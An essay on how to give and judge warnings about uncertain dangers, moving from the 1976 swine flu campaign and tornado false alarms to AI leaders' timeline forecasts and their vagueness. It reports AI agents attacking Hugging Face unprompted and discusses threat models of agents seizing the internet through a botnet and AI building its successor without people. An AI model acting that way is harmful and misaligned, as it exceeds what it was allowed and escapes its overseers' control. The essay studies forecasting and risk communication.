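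President Ford's campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu shows how a defensible warning can become tied to a response that nobody revised. When he announced the campaign in March 1976, Ford said that no one knew exactly how serious the threat could be, but that the country could not take a chance. It was reasonable to tell the public this, given the deaths from the 1918 flu and the new virus at Fort Dix.

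The advice behind the announcement was less open to revision. In a memo, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, had described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu without giving a probability, and had presented the choice as "go or no go". In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the federal government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more in March than they needed to and for handling the uncertainty in a way that left them unprepared to reconsider.

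By the autumn, no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10 per cent in March, and had thought that if one was coming, there was an 80 per cent chance of seeing other outbreaks by October. Six months without another outbreak should then have reduced their estimate to about 2 per cent (0.02 divided by 0.92).

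Vaccination began on 1 October anyway. Officials suspended it in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Early in 1977, the new administration removed Sencer from his post.

A 2 per cent chance of a severe pandemic might still have justified vaccinating some people, especially since nobody knew in October about the risk of paralysis. But the government could have published the lower estimate, reconsidered whether healthy adults needed the vaccine yet, and explained its decision. By contrast, the agencies tracking asteroid 2024 YR4 published a new figure whenever their estimate changed, so they had no large programme to defend when the danger disappeared.

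The harm from the injections and the money spent on them resulted from the precaution, so they belong in c in the formula, while the damage to public trust belongs in K. If critics count all of this against the original warning, they make false alarms look more harmful than they are. A forecaster can reduce the confusion by giving the warning and the recommendation separately, and by saying in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw each.

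### How large the credibility cost is likely to be

The tornado studies allow a rough estimate of how much a false alarm reduces attention to later warnings. In the worked example, a heeded warning saved 50 units, the precaution cost 5, and there was an 85 per cent chance that the danger would come later if it did not come early. The table below assumes that, without a new false alarm, 60 per cent of people would heed the later warning. An established warner has been wrong in three of its four warnings, so another false alarm raises its share of false alarms to 80 per cent. A new warner has been wrong in one of two, so its share rises to 67 per cent.

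| Assumption about one more false alarm | Fall in the share who heed the later warning | Credibility cost K | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, as Lim and colleagues found | 0 points | 0 | 10% |
| Established warner, using the effect on any protective action in Trainor and colleagues | 2 points | 1 | 12% |
| New warner, using the same effect | 8 points | 3.5 | 16% |
| New warner, using the larger effect on taking shelter | 20 points | 8.6 | 23% |

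A warning at 20 per cent is worth giving under the first three assumptions but not under the last. None of the assumed falls is close to the 94 points that would justify waiting until the danger is more likely than not. The evidence therefore supports some caution about warning at 10 or 15 per cent, especially by people with little reputation, but not staying silent until the probability reaches 50 per cent.

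These figures depend on the comparison with tornadoes, and K could be larger for AI. People in tornado country sometimes see the damage from a storm that forecasters warned about, which reminds them why warnings matter. If the danger from AI is a single catastrophe, the public may hear only false alarms until it happens. One prominent failed warning could also discredit people who had given later dates or lower odds. These are reasons to suspect the last two rows are closer to the truth than the first two.

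Other considerations make K smaller. The tornado warnings in these studies gave no probability, and the road-salting experiment and the study of blame suggest that stating a probability softens the reaction to a false alarm. The table also leaves out the trust a forecaster would lose by staying silent before a disaster. Precautions that require little of the public, such as monitoring, give people less to resent afterwards than mass vaccination does.

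Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022) adapts Aesop's fable to warnings about unlikely dangers. The boy cries that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he repeats the warning, but only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods's moral is that people should expect many false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe, and should not treat them as strong evidence that it will never happen.

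Two false alarms were little evidence that the boy's estimates were wrong. Even if his estimates were perfect, there was a 90 per cent chance that his first two alarms would both be false. If the villagers had wondered whether the true chance of a wolf was 5 per cent or only 0.5 per cent, they would have needed about 65 false alarms in a row before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

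But a villager who understands probability might still reasonably stay in bed. A commenter under Grace's essay pointed out that a wolf may harm the shepherd a hundred times as much as an alarm does, but harm his neighbours only ten times as much. If so, the neighbours should not get up for a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. In Woods's story the wolf eats the villagers too, so they had far more to lose, but they did not all have to run out every time. A reader of the parable suggested copying counter-terrorism agencies, which agree in advance how to respond at each level of alert, so the village could have sent two people with a lantern when the chance was 5 per cent.

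## What AI leaders have said about early dangers, and how it was received

Leaders of AI companies usually name a danger and a rough date but, unlike the boy in Woods's parable, don't say how likely they think it is. That makes their warnings hard to judge afterwards. A fair judgment needs a probability, a date, an event defined well enough for opponents to agree on whether it has happened, and a promise to revise the estimate in public. Most of the best-known statements of 2025 and 2026 lacked at least one of these.

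### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came closer than its rivals to announcing an official date. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan, and in a post about them it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had introduced the term "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

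The post credited the expectation to Amodei's essay, but Amodei had written there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) told the White House only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Yet it also stated there that powerful AI will be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. A reader might reasonably take "could" to mean 20 per cent, "expect" to mean more than 50 per cent, and "will" to mean near certainty about the later date.

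Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared these wordings in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, posted in November 2025. He assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50 per cent, and put his own estimate at about 6 per cent. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise. He still thought that powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, and that even a 6 per cent chance of it by early 2027 was very concerning.

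He then gave his own definition of powerful AI, which could do three things almost without human help: carry out AI research, do the remote scientific work of any single company in most fields, and do the great majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false.

Greenblatt knew of no Anthropic forecasts for early 2026 that would test its view sooner, so he made a schedule for the company by compressing the one in "AI 2027" to about 60 per cent of its length. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers at AI companies almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would replace them in December. Greenblatt himself expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year. His main evidence came from METR, an organisation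 that tests AI systems, which had found steady growth in the length of the software tasks they can complete. If that trend continued, AI would manage half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours by the end of 2026, which is far short of replacing engineers.

He also said in advance that if progress matched the fast schedule through June 2026, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 to perhaps 15 per cent and would think powerful AI as likely as not to arrive by the start of 2031.

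METR's measure then grew faster than Greenblatt's trend line. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Amodei's definition of powerful AI also includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but that AI remained remarkably bad at writing. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, he had written that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not," so neither outcome could prove him wrong.

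As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast has neither succeeded nor failed. If it fails, how much trust the company should lose depends on what probability it had in mind, which it never stated. For a reader who trusted Anthropic and Greenblatt equally beforehand, a miss should reduce confidence in Anthropic's forecast from 50 to about 35 per cent if Anthropic meant 50 per cent (0.50 / (0.50 + 0.94), where 0.94 is the chance of a miss under Greenblatt's forecast), but only to 44 per cent if it meant 25. A success would raise confidence to 89 per cent if Anthropic meant 50 per cent and to 81 if it meant 25.

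Numbers don't help much if nobody has defined what they measure. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months, and that it might write essentially all of it within twelve, but he did not say whose code he meant. Greenblatt thought the first prediction had failed, though he said the matter was complicated. He also thought the measure was poor, since Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic later said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, a figure that can be cited for or against the prediction.

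### Amodei's hedges in January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei (2026) wrote that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He said powerful AI might be one or two years away or considerably further out, but went on to assume a "decent chance" that it would come in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. Despite the disclaimer, these are claims about likelihood, and the reader has to guess whether a "decent chance" means 20 per cent or 50.

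The press repeated some of the hedges. Semafor fairly reported that such AI "could be two years away". It also reported that, judging by current improvements, AI would soon be better than humans at essentially everything. Amodei had said this would happen if the exponential growth in AI's abilities continued, which he said was not certain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

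To explain why tone matters, Amodei said that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He thought their calls for extreme measures, made without the evidence to justify them, had badly damaged credibility and made a backlash inevitable. He may be right, but the political swing he describes also coincided with a great deal of new money in AI, and he offers little evidence of which mattered more. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this account false and unhelpful, and objected that Amodei used "doomerism" to dismiss anyone more worried than himself.

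By June the predicted date was less clear. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the established trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which suggests a range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The far end of that range was about two years away, as the far end of Anthropic's range had been fifteen months earlier, in March 2025. The two statements are not strictly comparable, because the later one depends on the trends continuing. A sentence saying whether the company had changed its forecast would have saved readers from having to infer it.

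### Clark's odds and the warnings of September

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If the first figure runs to the end of 2027 and the event hasn't happened by then, his estimates imply a chance of about 43 per cent for 2028 alone (30 of the remaining 70 points). Because he gave both dates, listeners can tell that the danger would not have passed if 2027 ended without the event.

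Clark's odds are hard to reconcile with his company's forecast. According to Redwood Research, he confirmed in September 2025 that something like that forecast was still Anthropic's view. AI that meets Amodei's definition of powerful AI should be able to build its successor, yet Clark gave this a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027, while the forecast implied an even chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Perhaps Clark had become less confident, or perhaps Anthropic had used "expect" to mean only "could". Clark may also have allowed for people staying involved after AI no longer needed them.

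On 28 September 2026 Clark and others published a GovAI paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which warned of such an explosion without giving odds. His co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper's summary describes a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems and compress years of progress into months or less. Its main evidence is a report from Anthropic that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. According to the summary, some experts think AI could fully automate this work within the next few years.

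*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a warning whose authors consider such an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could all prevent it. They urge governments to prepare anyway, because once it begins "the window for action may close". This is a good argument for their first request, that companies report how much of their research AI is doing. Monitoring is a small enough burden that a plausible route to harm justifies it. They also propose a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, but they give no probability of an explosion. That omission matters a lot here, because such a burdensome measure might be worthwhile at 30 per cent and not at 3. A large group of authors could hardly agree on one figure, but they could have published the spread of their individual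 estimates.

Amodei (2026) described the most specific danger two weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was reacting partly to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that companies must therefore improve their models more slowly.

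Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and that President Trump rejected the idea. Others read the essay as anything from a marketing ploy to a proposal that did not go nearly far enough. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reported that Anthropic researchers had claimed, days before the essay appeared, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The claim specifies an event and a date, but "could" is consistent with any probability above zero.

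| Statement | Probability | Date | Event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Expect" in the post, "could" in the submission | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Powerful AI | The period has begun |
| Greenblatt, November 2025 | About 6% | Early 2027, judged in July 2027 | Powerful AI, as three kinds of automation | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Decent chance" | One to two years | Powerful AI | The period begins in January 2027 |
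| Clark, May 2026 | About 30%, then roughly 60% | By 2027, then by the end of 2028 | AI builds its successor without people | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026 | "Could" | 6 to 12 months | Agents capable of taking over the internet | The period begins in March 2027 |
| Hinton, Bengio, Clark and others, September 2026 | "Could" | "Next few years" for full automation | Years of progress in months or less | Not yet due |

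### "AI 2027" after publication

"AI 2027" published its probabilities and has kept revising them, which is more than most company leaders have done. Newspapers made the first revision look larger than it was.

The group's attempt to correct this gave the right numbers but still confused some people who care about the subject. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post that set out the old and new dates asked how the group could expect AI to surpass human coders only after AGI had arrived. The table gave 2028 as Lifland's most likely year for AGI and 2033 as his median for the superhuman coder. The reply was that 2028 was a mode and 2033 a median. Another commenter said it was no wonder that the press got the predictions wrong if a reader who trained conversational AI teams could not follow the tables.

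Within months of publication, a critic in a 2025 online discussion asked whether the authors had believed their date or had chosen one near enough to frighten people. The critic feared they were exhausting the public. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. By then, his even-odds date was the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate from the year before.

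His answer addresses the accusation of dishonesty, and the record supports it, since 2027 was his median when the drafting began. That distinguishes him from Aesop's boy, who lied about the wolf. But the critic had a second worry, which applies even to a sincere forecast. Another participant had suggested that the authors might see a 10 per cent chance where most people saw one a hundred times smaller, and might want people to think it through. The critic found that plausible, but thought most people turn 10 per cent into either "it won't happen" or "it will". The critic predicted that by 2028 the public would either have forgotten "AI 2027" or be citing its failure as a reason to dismiss warnings that were more likely to prove right.

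A third participant agreed that public attention leaned towards very early dates and expected this to cause trouble later. They still thought the emphasis was reasonable, because an early danger is the one that requires governments to act now, and they hoped someone would write a similar scenario with a later date. Someone replied that early dates spread because they are surprising, so the attention they get probably does not match what they deserve. Both points seem right. A companion scenario set in 2035 would have shown readers that the authors were describing one possibility among several, though it would probably have had a smaller audience.

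All of this happened before 2027, so it is too early to call "AI 2027" a false alarm, or to cite the revised medians as proof that it failed, as some people do. Some of its month-by-month story can be checked before then. In October 2025, Greenblatt judged that AI was roughly four months behind it.

### The slower forecasts

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project do not represent the full range of opinion. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, although in July 2026 he said he could not rule it out within nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, while people with strong forecasting records gave 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 per cent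 chance of AGI by 2050.

The panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could automate AI research, and set off the danger that Hinton and his co-authors describe, years before it met that definition. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's dates are therefore weak evidence against Clark's 30 per cent, but better evidence that a warning should not present any single view as the general opinion of experts.

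### What company leaders know and what they gain

People who run AI companies see models months before the public does, and they know how much of their own research AI is doing. The public learned of the rise from 1 to 26 per cent because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Greenblatt pointed out that AI company employees could judge fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research, while outsiders might have to wait for evidence. Someone with this knowledge has a stronger duty to report than an independent forecaster, whose silence deprives the public of one estimate among many.

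AI leaders also profit from being believed. A company that seems to be a year from superintelligence can attract investors, and one that helps to write the rules can write ones that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Quartz remarked that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentioned the company's coming share offering alongside his September warning. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* described fears of an AI bubble and doubts about whether the company's revenue could cover its debts. A chief executive in that position has good reason to want investors to think powerful AI is close.

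People with no shares to sell also face suspicion of hype. One reader told the AI Futures Project that its whole narrative was a scam that helped Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman get money from the Pentagon. Independent forecasters therefore lose some credibility when company leaders exaggerate.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha defended Amodei against the familiar charge that he was stoking fear to protect his market position. Ojha saw him as someone unusually close to the frontier who felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming. Amodei's proposals lend this some support. In June he asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block the release of unsafe models, including his own. In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. A company with Anthropic's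 revenue can meet such requirements more easily than a start-up can, so they do not rule out self-interest, but they burden the company more than publishing an essay does.

A warning is weak evidence of what a leader believes if an insincere leader would have given it too. Suppose 90 per cent of leaders who believed in a danger would warn of it, and so would 60 per cent of those who only wanted attention. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of sincerity at 60 per cent after hearing the warning. If 60 per cent of sincere leaders but only 15 per cent of insincere ones would let evaluators inside, that commitment would raise the chance from 50 to 80 per cent. Conduct can also lower the chance. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems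 twice as quickly as the year before.

A company leader's conflict of interest can lead them to understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify building the technology in order to make it safer. A leader may therefore exaggerate how soon powerful AI will come and understate how dangerous it will be. Outsiders cannot tell from the warning alone which distortion is larger, so assuming that the danger is smaller than the leader suggests may not correct for the conflict of interest.

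Sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate either. Greenblatt's reply is useful because he argued about rates of progress rather than motives, and outsiders should treat an insider's predicted date the same way. Companies would make the best use of their private knowledge by publishing the underlying measurements and how they made them. Anthropic, for instance, used its own models to rate how much of its research AI was leading. The evaluators who now work inside the company could check such figures and publish their own estimates, since they would see much of the same information as Amodei without having his ownership stake.

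### One warning rewritten

Amodei's sentence about the botnet gives a date and outlines an event, so it needs less revision than most. He might object to adding a probability. In November he criticised people who imagine that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do. He is right, and that is a reason to give two probabilities, one for the present course and one for the course he recommends. The difference between them is the benefit he claims for his proposals.

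A checkable version might read as follows. The figures are invented, and nobody should attribute them to him.

"We think there is a 25 per cent chance that, by 30 September 2027, some company's AI agents will be able to seize 10 million computers and hold them for a week, as judged by independent evaluators on an isolated test network. We think there is a 3 per cent chance that agents will do this on the real internet by then without anyone asking them to, though other informed estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If every leading company slowed down and admitted outside evaluators, we think our 3 per cent estimate would fall to 1 per cent. We sell AI, and statements like this one may affect our share price, so we have given the evaluators our evidence and asked them to publish their own estimate. We will revise our figures every three months. If the evaluators find in June 2027 that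 no agents can hold even 10,000 computers, we will cut our 25 per cent estimate to below 5 per cent and say that we were too worried."

The rewritten version separates what agents are able to do from what they do. Amodei's phrase "could be capable" refers only to ability, but many readers will have taken it to mean what agents will do. The separation also makes it possible to score the warning. A disaster with a 3 per cent chance will almost certainly not happen, and its absence will prove very little. The ability is much more likely to appear, and evaluators can test for it without waiting for a disaster.

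Readers can also use the figures in calculations, which they can't do with a phrase like "it's my worry that". If a botnet of this kind would cause $300 billion of damage, a 3 per cent chance of one means $9 billion of expected damage, and reducing the chance to 1 per cent would be worth $6 billion. A government could compare that with the cost of the slowdown.

Such numbers are guesses, but so is the "6–12 months" that Amodei published. A harder problem is that a heeded warning can look like a false alarm, as this one would if companies slowed down and the agents then failed the test. Greenblatt's deadline for powerful AI has the same weakness. The conditional figure helps a little, since it records beforehand what the forecaster expected a slowdown to achieve.

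### Ord's sentence

Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters cannot rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This message is short enough to say to a friend, and it prevents the most damaging misunderstanding about "AI 2027", because nobody who hears it could think that reaching 2030 without such AI had refuted the forecast. It also gives people a reason to prepare early without predicting that the AI will arrive early.

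"Cannot rule out" is the weak part because it covers both Greenblatt's 6 per cent for early 2027 and Clark's 60 per cent for the end of 2028, which call for very different responses. Astronomers also cannot rule out an undiscovered asteroid hitting Earth before 2030, and no event could prove such a statement wrong. It would have been better for Ord to give his own estimate of about one in five for the next five years.

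Whether the second half of the sentence is true depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. It is true for Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, and narrowly for Ord, whose median is only two years before 2040. But the answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply that AGI will probably not have arrived even by 2050. These forecasts are for different milestones, but a listener who later came across the panel's dates could reasonably feel misled.

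An almost equally short version could read, "Forecasters disagree, but some who have studied this closely think there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will be powerful enough to take over the world by early 2031. They think it will probably be that powerful before 2040, while others expect this after 2050 or not at all." Ord could truthfully say this in his own name, and he would need only one more sentence to explain what he wants done about the one-in-five chance.
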